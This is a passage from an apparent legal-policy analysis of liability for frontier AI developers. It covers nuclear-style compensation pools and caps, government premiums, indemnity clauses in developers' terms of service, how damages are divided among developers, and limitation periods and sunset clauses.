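Among the industries that *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) examines, nuclear power is the most direct parallel to frontier AI. The basic structure of nuclear liability carries over. Victims benefit if somebody has arranged money for compensation before an accident, and a pooled charge gives developers a reason to care about each other's safety.

The first difficulty is the small number of companies. Five AI developers paying $158 million each would raise only $790 million. The statute could instead require each developer to guarantee $2 billion for its own accidents, as in the insurance clause suggested earlier, and to contribute up to $1.6 billion more after any developer's catastrophe. That would provide up to $10 billion, with $2 billion from the responsible developer's guarantee and $8 billion from the five developers' contributions.

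Pooling also weakens each developer's financial incentive to reduce its own risk. If all five had the example developer's risks, each would still expect to pay $1 million a year for trillion-dollar catastrophes, the same as under a simple $10 billion cap. But only $360,000 of that would be for catastrophes it caused, with the other $640,000 for those caused by its rivals. Halving its own risk would therefore save it $180,000 a year instead of $500,000. Price-Anderson has this flaw because the operator that caused the accident pays the same share of the second tier as every other operator. An AI statute should let the pool pay the victims first and then recover the money from the responsible developer, up to the cap.

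The statute should also stop developers from leaving the pool while people still use their models. One of the 95 reactors the NRC counts, at San Onofre in California, no longer operates but still belongs to the nuclear industry's pool.

A harder problem is that nobody agrees on the worst case for AI. Engineers know how much radioactive material a reactor holds and where it is, so they can at least estimate how far it might spread. The sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are unclear, and expert estimates could easily differ by a factor of 1,000, so no cap is obviously large enough.

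It may also be unclear whether an AI accident has happened. Radiation is easy to detect, but an engineered epidemic might look natural for months, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". The statute should let a named official open the fund after finding that a covered model probably contributed to the harm. A court could review that finding later without delaying the first payments.

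Financial markets might supply another tier between the insurance and the pool. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high rate of interest but cost them some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Reti and Weil also think the bonds could push developers towards tougher safety standards. Since the bond money is set aside before the disaster, victims' compensation wouldn't depend on anyone's solvency. But the bonds would need a precise trigger, which brings back the problem of deciding what counts as an AI incident.

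### Charging for the harm above the cap

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover AI developers' liability for disasters too large for private insurance. Every developer that trained a model above a compute threshold would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run.

For the example developer with a $10 billion cap, the government would cover the other $990 billion of the trillion-dollar catastrophe. At a 0.01% yearly chance, an accurate premium for that coverage would be $99 million a year. Adding this to the $26 million brings the developer's total to $125 million, which equals the expected harm. The developer would buy the $1.5 million safety measure that halves the risk, because the measure would save $49.5 million in premiums alone.

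Near-miss damages aim to charge developers the same total as the premium, but the premium doesn't require a near-miss, a lawsuit or a jury's estimate of a tiny probability. Developers would also find a yearly premium much harder to ignore. Trout argues that punitive damages send such a noisy signal that developers might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety.

The premium would deter developers much better than it would compensate victims. At $99 million a year, the government would need 10,000 years to collect $990 billion, so after a catastrophe it would have to borrow nearly all the money. Only the federal government could even attempt that, and as Trout acknowledges, even a national government couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe. Trout also describes the premium as a Pigouvian tax, one equal to the harm an activity does to other people. A state could charge such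 a tax, but it shouldn't tell victims that they are insured.

### Why governments price these premiums badly

Price-Anderson sets a government indemnity fee of $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of a reactor's thermal capacity. A reactor with three million kilowatts would owe $90,000 a year before any reduction. An operator that trains its staff better or replaces worn valves pays the same fee, so Trout concludes that the fee can't have encouraged any precaution except building a smaller reactor. The law adjusts the pooled charge for inflation, but not this fee.

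An AI fee could repeat this mistake even if the amount were right on average. Suppose the government charged the example developer a flat $99 million based on the size of its models. The developer would still pay $125 million in total, but the fee wouldn't fall if the developer halved the trillion-dollar risk. The safety measure would therefore save the developer only $500,000 a year, so it would refuse to spend the $1.5 million.

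Experience won't correct a bad price either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the nuclear scheme has made a modest profit for the government, but almost any fee would be expected to do that when no accident has reached the upper tiers. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were 0.01%, an AI scheme would have a 99.5% chance of going fifty years without a claim, and it would look just as successful if it charged a tenth of the correct premium. Developers would lobby for lower fees, and future victims would be unlikely to oppose them because they wouldn't know they were going to be harmed.

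Trout would base the fees on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. Suppose it asks whether a certain model has more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The experts predict that 10% of them will say yes, but 25% do. In the standard version, an answer's score is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

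- Yes: ln(0.25 / 0.10) = 0.92
- No: ln(0.75 / 0.90) = −0.18

The method relies on people tending to think their own view is more common than others think it is. If most other respondents are honest, an honest answer therefore has the best chance of being surprisingly common.

The survey is a clever way to collect private information, and developers could reveal how risky they think a model is without disclosing security secrets. But the score doesn't depend on what actually happens, so if all the experts overlook the same danger, the survey will reward them for answers that leave it out.

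Developers also have a large financial interest in the answers. If the survey halved the estimated risk, the example developer would save $49.5 million a year. Trout suggests paying respondents much more for honest answers, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The second option seems better, but it gives developers a reason to exaggerate the risk of their competitors' models. Most respondents should therefore be independent experts, as Trout also recommends.

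Trout would make the fee depend on "effective compute", the training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A fee based on that alone would have the same defect as the nuclear fee, because two developers with equally large models would pay the same however careful they were. The survey should therefore cover each developer's own models and safeguards. The government should also charge again when a developer releases a model, because a fee for each training run doesn't account for how many people can use the model.

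The fees could pay for safety research. Under Trout's plan, developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many contributors. The usual formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum. If four developers gave a project $1 million each, it would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government, whereas a project that received $4 million from one developer would get nothing from the government. Matching contributions this way suits research that helps the whole industry. Developers could abuse it by agreeing to fund each other's projects, so Trout would add defences against collusion.

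### Is a cap worth its price?

Critics of Price-Anderson call it an unjustified subsidy because operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that it assures victims of money, perhaps sooner than ordinary lawsuits would. Both can be right, because the tiers can provide that money without the cap that creates the subsidy. Germany, for example, has guaranteed money for victims without capping liability.

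The best argument for a cap is that it may persuade companies and insurers to accept a risk they would otherwise avoid. The nuclear industry still considers liability caps essential for building new reactors. The argument is weaker for AI because developers already raise enormous sums without a cap.

Trout adds that a government can't credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help or to let a vital industry collapse. Taxpayers therefore already bear much of the risk and receive nothing for it. This is a good argument for charging developers a premium, but not for capping their liability without one.

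It seems best for a legislature to start with unlimited liability and a limited amount of guaranteed money. It could then offer developers a cap in exchange for the pooled charge and a premium that reflects each developer's risk. If it granted the cap first, it would probably never get the premium.

### The clauses a cap needs

The cap should equal the total the tiers can pay, or the share of the developer's assets if that is larger. Price-Anderson uses the first method, so its cap rises when insurers offer more cover. The act also requires the regulator to adjust the pooled charge for changes in consumer prices at least once every five years. The same adjustment rule would suit AI, as long as it covered every dollar amount in the statute.

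The cap should use the same definition of "incident" as the severity threshold. Otherwise, a developer whose faulty update caused many disasters could try to count them as one incident under the cap and as separate incidents under the threshold.

A developer should lose the cap if it acted recklessly or if its breach of a listed safety duty contributed to the harm. The list could include hiding dangerous test results and letting insurance lapse. Price-Anderson's limit has no such exception. In a trillion-dollar catastrophe, losing a $10 billion cap would expose another $10 billion of the example developer's assets, and $390 billion of the richest company's. The limits for insurers and the other pool members should stay the same, since they did nothing wrong.

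The government should also be able to impose fines before anyone gets hurt. The Energy Department covers the liability of contractors at its nuclear sites, so they don't pay damages themselves. But it can fine them for safety violations, and their employees can face prosecution for knowing and wilful ones.

The statute must specify who gets paid first if the money runs short. Suppose a catastrophe caused 20,000 deaths, valued at $10 million each, and $800 billion of other losses. If everyone shared a $10 billion fund in proportion to their losses, each family would receive $100,000, and a company that lost $5 billion would receive $50 million. Paying the first $300,000 for each death before anything else would use $6 billion and leave $4 billion for the remaining claims. Insurers seeking reimbursement for what they paid their customers should be paid last.

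Once a court finds that damages from an accident may exceed the Price-Anderson cap, nobody can pay out more than 15% of the available money, or about $2.4 billion, without the court's approval. The court must then adopt a plan that divides the money between injuries, property damage and illnesses that victims may not discover until years later. The court also limits legal costs to reasonable amounts. An AI statute could copy these rules nearly unchanged.

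Victims also need some money immediately. After Three Mile Island, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and asked them to return any money they didn't use. Recipients sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers later paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. An AI statute should require payments for medical care, funerals and living expenses within, say, 30 days of the official's decision to open the fund. Accepting these payments shouldn't affect a victim's right to claim more.

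Finally, a cap does little if victims can avoid it by suing under another law. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act preserves claims for negligence and product liability, so a state that added a $10 billion cap to it would limit only the strict liability claim. Trout would make the capped claim the only one. A compromise would make developers strictly liable up to the cap and liable for negligence above it. Only negligent developers would lose the benefit of the cap, so the separate exception for recklessness would be unnecessary. Developers and their investors would have less certainty, but this seems acceptable because developers would keep a reason to be careful about the largest harms.

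An exclusive remedy could also leave victims with less insurance of their own. American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because Price-Anderson covers them. If insurers extended their new AI exclusions from business policies to household ones, a family whose home burned down in an AI-caused disaster might have to wait for a share of the fund. The statute should forbid AI exclusions in household policies.

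A state can't make its own remedy fully exclusive, because it can't abolish federal claims and a court in another state may apply its own law to victims who live there. The Price-Anderson Act avoids much of this problem by letting defendants move every lawsuit over a nuclear accident into one federal court, which can divide the money among all the victims. A state can enact uncapped strict liability on its own, but a reliable cap with several tiers of compensation probably requires an act of Congress.

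## Contracts that shift liability and the division of damages

A contract may let a developer recover from someone else what it owes under a statute. The main device is an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover another's liability. Developers' contracts also contain waivers of claims, limits on damages, and arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. These terms bind only people who accepted the contract, so they can't take away the claim of a stranger whose computers an AI agent has wrecked. But after the developer pays the stranger, an indemnity clause lets the developer recover that money from its customer.

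### What developers' terms provide

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* requires business customers to pay for any third party's claim related to the applications they build on OpenAI's models, with no exception for accidents caused by the model. The agreement limits most of OpenAI's liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, but does not limit this indemnity from the customer. A newer version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern individual accounts, also require any business that uses such an account to pay for third-party claims related to that use.

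Suppose a software company pays the example developer $60,000 a year on terms like those of May 2025, and builds an agent that orders supplies. If the agent breaks into a stranger's systems and causes $5 million in damage, the developer can demand the $5 million from the software company. If the agent instead destroys $5 million worth of the software company's own records, the company can usually recover no more than $60,000 from the developer.

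Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require less of customers, who must cover claims related to the prompts and data they provide, or to uses that break Anthropic's rules, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own misconduct or violation of law. The customer's duty could still be broad, since almost everything an agent does begins with a prompt. Anthropic also requires arbitration and limits damages to a year's fees, even for strict product liability. Under xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, from April 2025, the customer agrees that xAI isn't liable for damage that "any third party" blames on a model's output, though this can't stop the third party from suing.

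OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google all agree to indemnify customers against certain claims of copyright or other intellectual property infringement. Google Cloud covers claims about both its training data and what its models generate. The exceptions can be broad. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, the indemnity for output doesn't apply if the customer modified the output or combined it with another company's products. These indemnities wouldn't cover a stranger's injuries or a hacked server, but they suggest that developers will take on a risk when enough of their customers worry about it.

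Very large customers can also get better terms. The version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* approved for US government buyers in April 2026 doesn't require customers to indemnify OpenAI, has no arbitration clause, and doesn't limit damages for injury or death caused by negligence. Bargaining power may not fully explain these terms, because federal law generally forbids agencies to promise open-ended indemnities. A start-up has neither that legal restriction nor a government's purchasing budget to help it negotiate.

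Terms of service can also shift liability by supplying evidence that a user was negligent. OpenAI's service terms make users responsible for what agents do on their behalf and for supervising those agents appropriately. Under Rhode Island's 2026 bill, H 8052, a user's negligence can defeat the strict liability claim, so a developer could cite the supervision clause as evidence of negligence. A statute with a defence like that should bar developers from using their own terms to prove what a user should have done or anticipated.

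### Three bans compared

The remedies in the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act override contrary contract terms, including those that require arbitration, limit liability, or choose the court or governing law for claims under the act. The act separately voids any term that requires "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the act.

The U.S. Senate's AI LEAD Act forbids terms that waive a right, rule out a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability. The ban covers contracts between developers and deployers and both groups' terms and conditions, but it doesn't mention indemnities. A developer would argue that an indemnity doesn't limit its liability, since it still owes the victim the full amount. A deployer has a decent reply if the developer is insolvent and the deployer has paid in its place. The bill lets the deployer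 recover that money from the developer, and an indemnity requiring the deployer to cover the developer's liability would waive that right.

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have voided contract terms that waived or burdened the enforcement of liability under the bill, or that shifted liability to someone "in exchange for their use or access" of the developer's products. This wording suits customer contracts and wouldn't affect a data supplier that agreed, for a fee, to cover damage from faulty training data. But the clause would have applied only to liability from "a violation", a word that also causes trouble in the ARCH Act's right to sue. A drafter who copies the clause should make it apply to "liability under this Act" instead.

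| Contract term | ARCH Act | AI LEAD Act | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User waives the right to sue | Overridden | Unenforceable | Void |
| User must arbitrate | Overridden, subject to federal law | Probably unenforceable | Probably void, subject to federal law |
| Damages limited to a year's fees | Overridden | Unenforceable if unreasonable | Probably void |
| Customer indemnifies developer | Void | Unclear | Void |
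| Paid supplier indemnifies developer | Void | Probably valid | Valid |
| Insurer covers developer | Void if read literally | Valid | Valid |

Only the AI LEAD Act lets people sue over a forbidden term itself. If a term is merely void, a developer loses little by leaving it in the contract, where it may frighten customers who don't know the law.

State bans on arbitration may be unenforceable because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements. OpenAI's terms of use cite the Act. In *Marmet Health Care Center v. Brown* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected West Virginia's rule against enforcing agreements to arbitrate injury and death claims against nursing homes. Many users will probably still end up in arbitration under a state statute, but people who never agreed to the terms won't. Congress can make an exception to the Federal Arbitration Act,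 but courts expect such exceptions to be clear, and the AI LEAD Act never uses the word "arbitration".

The ARCH Act's indemnity ban also has gaps because it covers only liability under the act. A developer could still pass on the whole cost of a $50 million accident, which falls below the severity threshold. After a catastrophe, victims would probably sue for negligence as well as strict liability. The developer could settle all the claims, describe the payment as compensation for negligence, and claim it back from a deployer. Extending the ban to "any liability arising from harm covered by this Act" would prevent this relabeling.

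The act overrides contract terms about where to bring "claims under this Act", but that doesn't cover a developer's suit against its customer on an indemnity, which is a contract claim. If Vermont passed the act, a Vermont start-up might have to persuade an arbitrator in San Francisco that Vermont's public policy voids a contract governed by California law. The ban should expressly apply whatever law or forum the contract selects.

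### How a ban on indemnities could void insurance

In a liability insurance policy, an insurer promises to indemnify the developer and usually to defend it in court. The insurer isn't a frontier AI developer, so the ARCH Act, read literally, voids every policy that covers liability under the act, including any that an insurance mandate required the developer to buy.

A court would probably reject a reading that voids insurance. The act's findings describe the problem as contracts that pass liability to "downstream providers and deployers", and voiding insurance would leave victims with less money. But an insurer facing a $500 million claim would have good reason to try the argument, and victims could wait years for a ruling. The same reading would void a parent company's promise to cover its subsidiary's liability, if the parent doesn't run the subsidiary day to day and so isn't a frontier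 developer itself. The parent could make that promise to regulators and then refuse to pay after an accident.

Construction law dealt with this problem long ago. Many states void contracts that make a subcontractor pay for the general contractor's negligence, and their statutes commonly exempt insurance:

- Illinois exempts construction bonds and insurance contracts outright.
- California and New York protect insurance contracts and other agreements issued by an "admitted insurer", meaning one licensed in the state.
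- Texas exempts insurance policies, but also voids terms that make a subcontractor buy cover for the contractor where a direct indemnity would be void.

The Illinois exemption is the simplest, but a developer could get around it by requiring each customer to buy a policy that names the developer as an insured party. The customer would then pay the premium for the developer's liability. Texas law prevents this. The California and New York wording is risky for AI because companies often insure unusual risks with insurers that aren't licensed in their state. Somebody would argue that "admitted insurer" excludes those insurers.

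A repaired clause could combine the Illinois and Texas approaches with SB 1047's focus on customers:

> A contract term is void if it requires a customer to indemnify, defend or hold harmless a covered developer for any liability arising from harm covered by this Act, or to buy insurance against that liability for the developer. This section applies whatever law or forum the contract selects. It does not affect an insurance policy, bond or guarantee that the developer or its affiliate arranges and pays for, whether or not the insurer is licensed in this State.

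The statute would define a customer as anyone who uses, resells or builds on the developer's models. A separate sentence should protect any mutual insurer or industry pool that the statute creates.

### Should companies be free to bargain over liability?

Weil and Arnold (2025) would give developers, users and intermediaries "wide latitude" to waive and allocate liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, because those victims have no contract with anyone involved. They make this proposal in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft of the California frontier policy report. They see private allocation as a way to reduce excessive litigation, and expect it to work better if developers disclose more and outsiders evaluate the models.

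Weil and Arnold's exception certainly rules out a contract that takes away a stranger's claim, which no contract could do anyway. It might also rule out an indemnity for a stranger's claim, although that would only change which company pays, not the stranger's rights. They also say that transparency helps companies allocate liability "via indemnification", so they may well accept such indemnities between informed companies.

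The Future of Life Institute replies in effect that most deployers aren't informed, since smaller firms have little ability to test or fix the model. The published terms partly support this argument. A start-up that clicks "I agree" doesn't negotiate the indemnity and can't see the developer's internal test results. But the argument doesn't apply to a bank that negotiates for months and employs its own AI security team.

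Weil and Arnold add that excessive litigation is least worrying where the trigger for liability is clear and rare, as with extreme risks. That weakens their argument for contractual freedom if a statute covers only catastrophes. Their argument better supports letting businesses agree in advance who pays for wrong invoices and deleted files.

### Does a ban only raise prices?

Between well-informed companies that can pay, banning indemnities might not change who bears the cost of harm. Suppose a bank's use of a model creates $100,000 a year of expected harm to strangers. The developer charges the bank $400,000 a year and the bank indemnifies the developer, so the bank's total expected cost is $500,000. If the legislature bans the indemnity, the developer will charge $500,000, and the bank will be no better off.

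An indemnity from a single small customer shifts little of the developer's expected liability. Suppose a start-up with $3 million in assets has a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a $50 million accident, or $100,000 of expected harm a year. The start-up can pay at most $3 million, so its indemnity saves the developer only $6,000 a year. The developer bears the other $94,000 with or without the indemnity. Banning such indemnities would raise the price the start-up pays by about $6,000 a year and spare it from bankruptcy over a fault it couldn't find.

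The case for a ban is much stronger when one fault affects many customers at once. Suppose the example developer's $2 billion accident would happen through 1,000 customers, each of whom would owe the developer a $2 million indemnity and could pay it. The developer's expected payment for that risk would fall from $20 million a year to nothing. Without the indemnities, it would have spent $6 million a year on a measure that halved the risk, because the measure would have saved it $10 million a year. The indemnities remove its direct reason to buy the measure. The customers would together save $10 million a year from the measure, but each would save only $10,000, too little to justify investigating the developer's model.

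In theory, customers could get the developer to pay for the measure by paying more for a safer model, but only if they can tell which model is safer. Weil and Arnold's transparency measures would help, and one large customer might do the testing for everybody. Leaving the cost with the developer, which can fix the fault once for all 1,000 customers, still seems simpler.

Banning the indemnity may make the deployer less careful. Suppose the bank could halve its $100,000 of expected harm by spending $20,000 a year on human review of the agent's riskier actions. With the indemnity, the review saves the bank $50,000, so the bank pays for it. If the indemnity is banned and the developer charges a flat price, the saving goes to the developer. The bank would still pay for the review if it expected a court to find it negligent otherwise. The developer could also offer a discount for human review,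 or require it as a condition of access and check the records.

The start-up wouldn't buy the same review even with an indemnity, because halving its risk would save it only $3,000 a year. So indemnities do most to encourage care among customers rich enough to pay them. A sensible compromise would ban ordinary customers from giving indemnities but allow companies with, say, more than $1 billion in net assets to negotiate them individually. The developer would remain fully liable to victims, so they would lose nothing from the indemnity. If the developer went bankrupt, victims might even gain, because its claim against the bank could add to the money available to pay them.

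### Who is exempt

Channelling means placing all liability for an event on one party and exempting the others. Under the ARCH Act, only frontier developers in the chain of development can be liable. The act expressly exempts deployers, resellers, cloud providers, users, universities, suppliers of data and tools, and firms that build the model into products. A company loses the exemption if it shares day-to-day control with a developer in the chain.

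This is only partial channelling, because the exemption covers only liability "under this Act". A hospital that carelessly deployed a model could still face a negligence suit over the same catastrophe, so it keeps some reason to be careful. But insurers must still divide their limited capacity among several defendants, which Trout's fully exclusive liability would avoid.

The act doesn't settle what happens when both the developer and the hospital are at fault. A developer that has paid the victims may seek contribution, meaning reimbursement of part of the award, from "other responsible developers". It might also have a claim against the hospital under the state's ordinary contribution law, but the hospital would argue that the exemption protects it. If the victims sue the hospital first, the act gives the hospital no express right to recover from the developer.

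The AI LEAD Act does better on the second point, since a deployer that pays damages in a developer's place can recover its payment and its legal fees. If the deployer was partly at fault, it can recover only the developer's share. A strict liability statute should borrow this rule and also let a developer that has paid the victims recover a careless deployer's share, or the whole amount from a customer that caused the harm deliberately. Deployers would then have a reason to be careful even if the developer's standard terms contain no indemnity.

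### Dividing damages among developers

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any one of several liable parties. The ARCH Act applies this rule to all frontier developers in the chain, who then divide the cost according to "proportionate causal contribution". The court considers how much each developer's work on the model's capabilities caused the harm, how much each contributed to the way the model was deployed, and how close each developer's actions were to the harm in time and function.

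These factors don't produce a percentage by themselves. Suppose the example developer trained a base model that, on its own, had a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a $2 billion accident. A second frontier developer fine-tuned it to act independently, which raised the chance to 1%. If the base model is counted first, the example developer contributed a fifth of the risk and would owe $400 million. If the fine-tuning is counted first, it adds no risk, because it is harmless without a base model, so the example developer would owe the full $2 billion. Averaging the two results, a method economists call the Shapley value, gives the example developer a 60% share, or $1.2 billion.

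The act's third factor favours the first answer, because the fine-tuning came later and was closer to the harm. That seems right if the second developer knew what it was starting with, because it then pays for the risk its own decision added. The statute should expressly adopt this method but let the court depart from it if the first developer concealed a danger.

Now suppose the second developer has only $100 million left when the accident happens. Its share is 80%, or $1.6 billion, so it is $1.5 billion short. This table compares joint and several liability with several liability, under which each developer owes only its own share.

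| Rule | Example developer pays | Second developer pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $1.9 billion | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Several only | $400 million | $100 million | $500 million |

At a 1% yearly chance, the example developer would expect to pay $19 million a year under the first rule and $4 million under the second. The first rule is harsh on a developer whose share was only a fifth. But the victims had no share, and the developer could have checked the other company's finances or demanded proof of insurance before licensing the base model. A developer that publishes its weights can't take these precautions, which is another reason to be careful about publishing dangerous ones.

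The ARCH Act lets frontier developers replace the statutory shares with their own by contract, because it voids only indemnities from companies that aren't frontier developers. The second developer could promise to cover the entire $2 billion. Weil and Arnold's argument for contractual freedom is persuasive here, since both companies understand the technology and the victims can still collect from either. But the promise would be worth no more than the $100 million the second developer has.

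When three developers are liable, the act needs a rule for who covers the share of a developer that can't pay. Suppose the example developer's share is 20%, a bankrupt developer's is 40%, and a solvent third developer's is 40%. The victims collect all $2 billion from the example developer, which recovers $800 million from the third. The example developer therefore pays $1.2 billion and the third pays $800 million, although the third contributed twice as much to the harm. If the act divided the bankrupt developer's $800 million between the other two in proportion to their shares, the example developer would pay a total of $667 million and the third $1.33 billion. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law from 1977, reallocates uncollectible shares in this way.

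The AI LEAD Act's rule for dividing damages is contradictory. When a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". But liability for one's own portion is several liability. If a bankrupt developer caused 80% of the harm, a solvent deployer would argue that it owes only 20%, and the victim would cite "jointly and severally" to claim the full amount. If Congress wants to protect victims, it should delete "the portion of".

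Finally, the ARCH Act gives a right of contribution only to a developer "held liable". A developer that settled with every victim might not qualify, so it would have a reason to go to trial instead. Adding "or that pays a reasonable settlement" would remove that reason. The other developers should be able to challenge the settlement amount, because they will have to pay part of it.

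## Effective dates, time limits, sunset clauses and review

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) would take effect on passage, and the New York State Assembly's A 8833 would take effect immediately. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would take effect after 90 days, with the number in brackets so that each state can choose its own. The AI LEAD Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), would apply to any suit filed on or after the day of enactment, even if the harm and the conduct that caused it came earlier.

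Ninety days gives a developer enough time to postpone a launch but probably not to arrange insurance. Liability policies commonly run for a year, so a developer that renewed just before enactment would have a policy priced for the old law. A statute could start liability after 90 days and the insurance requirement after a year, when every annual policy will have come up for renewal. The longer delay would also give the state time to set up an insurer of last resort.

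### Models that are already out

Courts presume that a new statute doesn't attach new consequences to events that were over before it passed, unless the legislature clearly says otherwise. The leading federal case is *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). The presumption is hard to apply here because training, release and injury may be years apart. Suppose a developer releases a model in 2026, a state passes the ARCH Act in 2027, and the model causes a catastrophe in 2028. The victims would argue that the harm came after the act. The developer would reply that the act declares "development, training, and release" abnormally dangerous, and that all three were finished before the act passed. This reply is weaker against the Rhode Island and New York bills, which attach liability to what the model does, but none of these texts settles the question.

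A legislature can usually impose civil liability for past conduct if the statute clearly says so. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Supreme Court let Congress make coal companies compensate miners with black lung disease who had left the industry before the law passed. But in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), five justices refused to let Congress charge a company for the health care of miners it had employed decades earlier, though not all for the same reason. Some state constitutions, including those of Ohio and Texas, also restrict retroactive laws. In *Landgraf*, the Court warned that retroactive punitive damages would raise a serious constitutional question, so a state that adopts near-miss damages should apply them only to conduct after the statute takes effect.

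The AI LEAD Act's approach is the hardest to justify by its effect on incentives. If the example developer's $2 billion accident had already happened, making the company strictly liable would help the victims but couldn't prevent the accident. The strongest incentive argument for the approach is that developers who expect such a law might take more care before it passes.

Liability for future harm from an old model is hardly retroactive if the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer decides every day whether to keep offering it. But a developer that published a model's weights years ago can't withdraw them, and could do almost nothing useful in response to new liability. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 act has a grandfather clause for existing systems, according to *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*. Such a clause may be reasonable for permits, but in a liability statute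 it would exempt the models that people already use.

An exemption for old weights should cover only weights published before the date of enactment, rather than before the effective date. Otherwise developers would have 90 days to publish new weights under the exemption.

> This Act applies to harm that occurs on or after the effective date, regardless of when the developer trained or released the model. It does not apply to harm from model weights that the developer published before the date of enactment, unless the developer was operating the model when the model caused the harm.

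### How long victims have to sue

Under the ARCH Act, a victim has six years to sue from the date they discovered the injury, or reasonably should have. The AI LEAD Act allows only four years, but the period starts when the victim discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause.

The AI LEAD Act's four-year limit may give victims more time to sue than the ARCH Act's six-year limit. Suppose someone falls ill in an epidemic in 2028, and investigators trace the pathogen to an AI model in 2035. The ARCH Act's six years would end in 2034, because the victim knew about the illness from the start. The AI LEAD Act's four years would start when the cause was discovered and end in 2039. A drafter should combine the two and give victims six years from the time they knew, or should have known, that a covered model probably caused the injury.

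The Rhode Island and New York bills set no time limit for suing, so ordinary state law would apply. Both states generally allow three years for personal injury claims, and New York usually counts those years from the injury rather than its discovery. The epidemic victim would probably have lost the claim in 2031.

The AI LEAD Act also pauses the limitations period while "a complaint against a developer or deployer" is pending. This helps someone who spends two years suing a hospital before learning that the fault lay with the model. But the clause doesn't specify whose complaint, so a claimant could argue that anyone's suit against the same developer pauses the period for everyone. Adding "by the claimant, or on behalf of a class that includes the claimant" would fix this.

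Developers and insurers would prefer a time limit that runs from the model's release, because they would then know when their exposure ended. Lawyers call such a limit a statute of repose. In 1994, Congress passed one for makers of small aircraft that bars most suits over accidents more than 18 years after delivery. The ARCH Act's five-year period for published weights works similarly.

A limit that runs from release can end a claim before the injury happens. Under a ten-year limit, a person whom the model injured in the eleventh year could never sue. The comparison with aircraft is also weak, because 18 years of safe flight is some evidence that a plane's design is sound, whereas an old model may become dangerous when someone connects it to new tools. If insurers need a final date, it seems better to count from the injury and set an outer limit of perhaps 20 years, with an exception for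 developers that hid their part in the harm.

### The case for an expiry date

A sunset clause ends a statute on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The Rhode Island, New York and ARCH texts do not have one, although AI seems to be the kind of subject for which scholars recommend sunset clauses.

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, makes the best-known case for temporary laws. When legislators know little about a problem, their first attempt is likely to be wrong, and an expiry date makes a later legislature decide again with better information. This matters most for newly recognised risks, because people tend to overestimate a danger just after a vivid event. A temporary law lets legislators respond without yet making a long-term commitment. It is also almost certainly easier to pass at first, since opponents know they will get another chance, which makes it attractive for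 a bill that has failed twice in Rhode Island.

Gersen adds that lobbyists should be more honest if they must return to the same legislators in a few years. This would be valuable if true, because developers know much more about their models than legislatures do, but Gersen's own case study counts against it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers told Congress that terrorism, unlike natural disasters, was uniquely uninsurable. They did not mention that the industry had asked the three previous Congresses for similar government support against natural disasters.

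In *Lasting legislation*, Kysar (2011) rejects much of the theory, arguing that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the political process. Gersen's examples are mixed, since Congress made a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers permanent despite extensive evidence that it barely affected hiring, but let a tax break for employer-paid legal services expire in 1992.

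The more serious problem for a liability statute is that a firm may not invest in safety if it expects the law to lapse. Suppose the example developer could spend $60 million once on a system that would halve its $2 billion risk for ten years. Under a permanent statute, the system would save the developer $10 million a year, or $100 million in total, so it would buy the system. If the statute expired after five years and the developer expected no renewal, it would save only $50 million and would not buy the system. The purchase would make sense only if the developer saw at least a 20% chance of a five-year renewal. Gersen points out that legislators may then see little improvement and end a law that would have worked if it had been permanent.

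Legislators may also learn very little about catastrophes from an AI statute's first few years. Suppose five developers each have a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion accident. There is a 78% chance that no such accident happens in five years. If the statute halved the risk, that chance would rise to 88%. A legislature that saw five years without such an accident could hardly tell whether the law had reduced the risk.

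### Two renewal records

The Price-Anderson Act and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, or TRIA, both began as temporary responses to risks that private insurers wouldn't fully cover.

| | Price-Anderson Act | TRIA |
|---|---|---|
| First term | 1957 to 1967 | 2002 to 2005 |
| Extended in | 1965, 1975, 1988, 2005 and 2024 | 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019 |
| Lapses | Some authority, 1987 to 1988 and between 2002 and 2006 | 12 days, ending in January 2015 |
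| Current expiry date | End of 2065 | End of 2027 |

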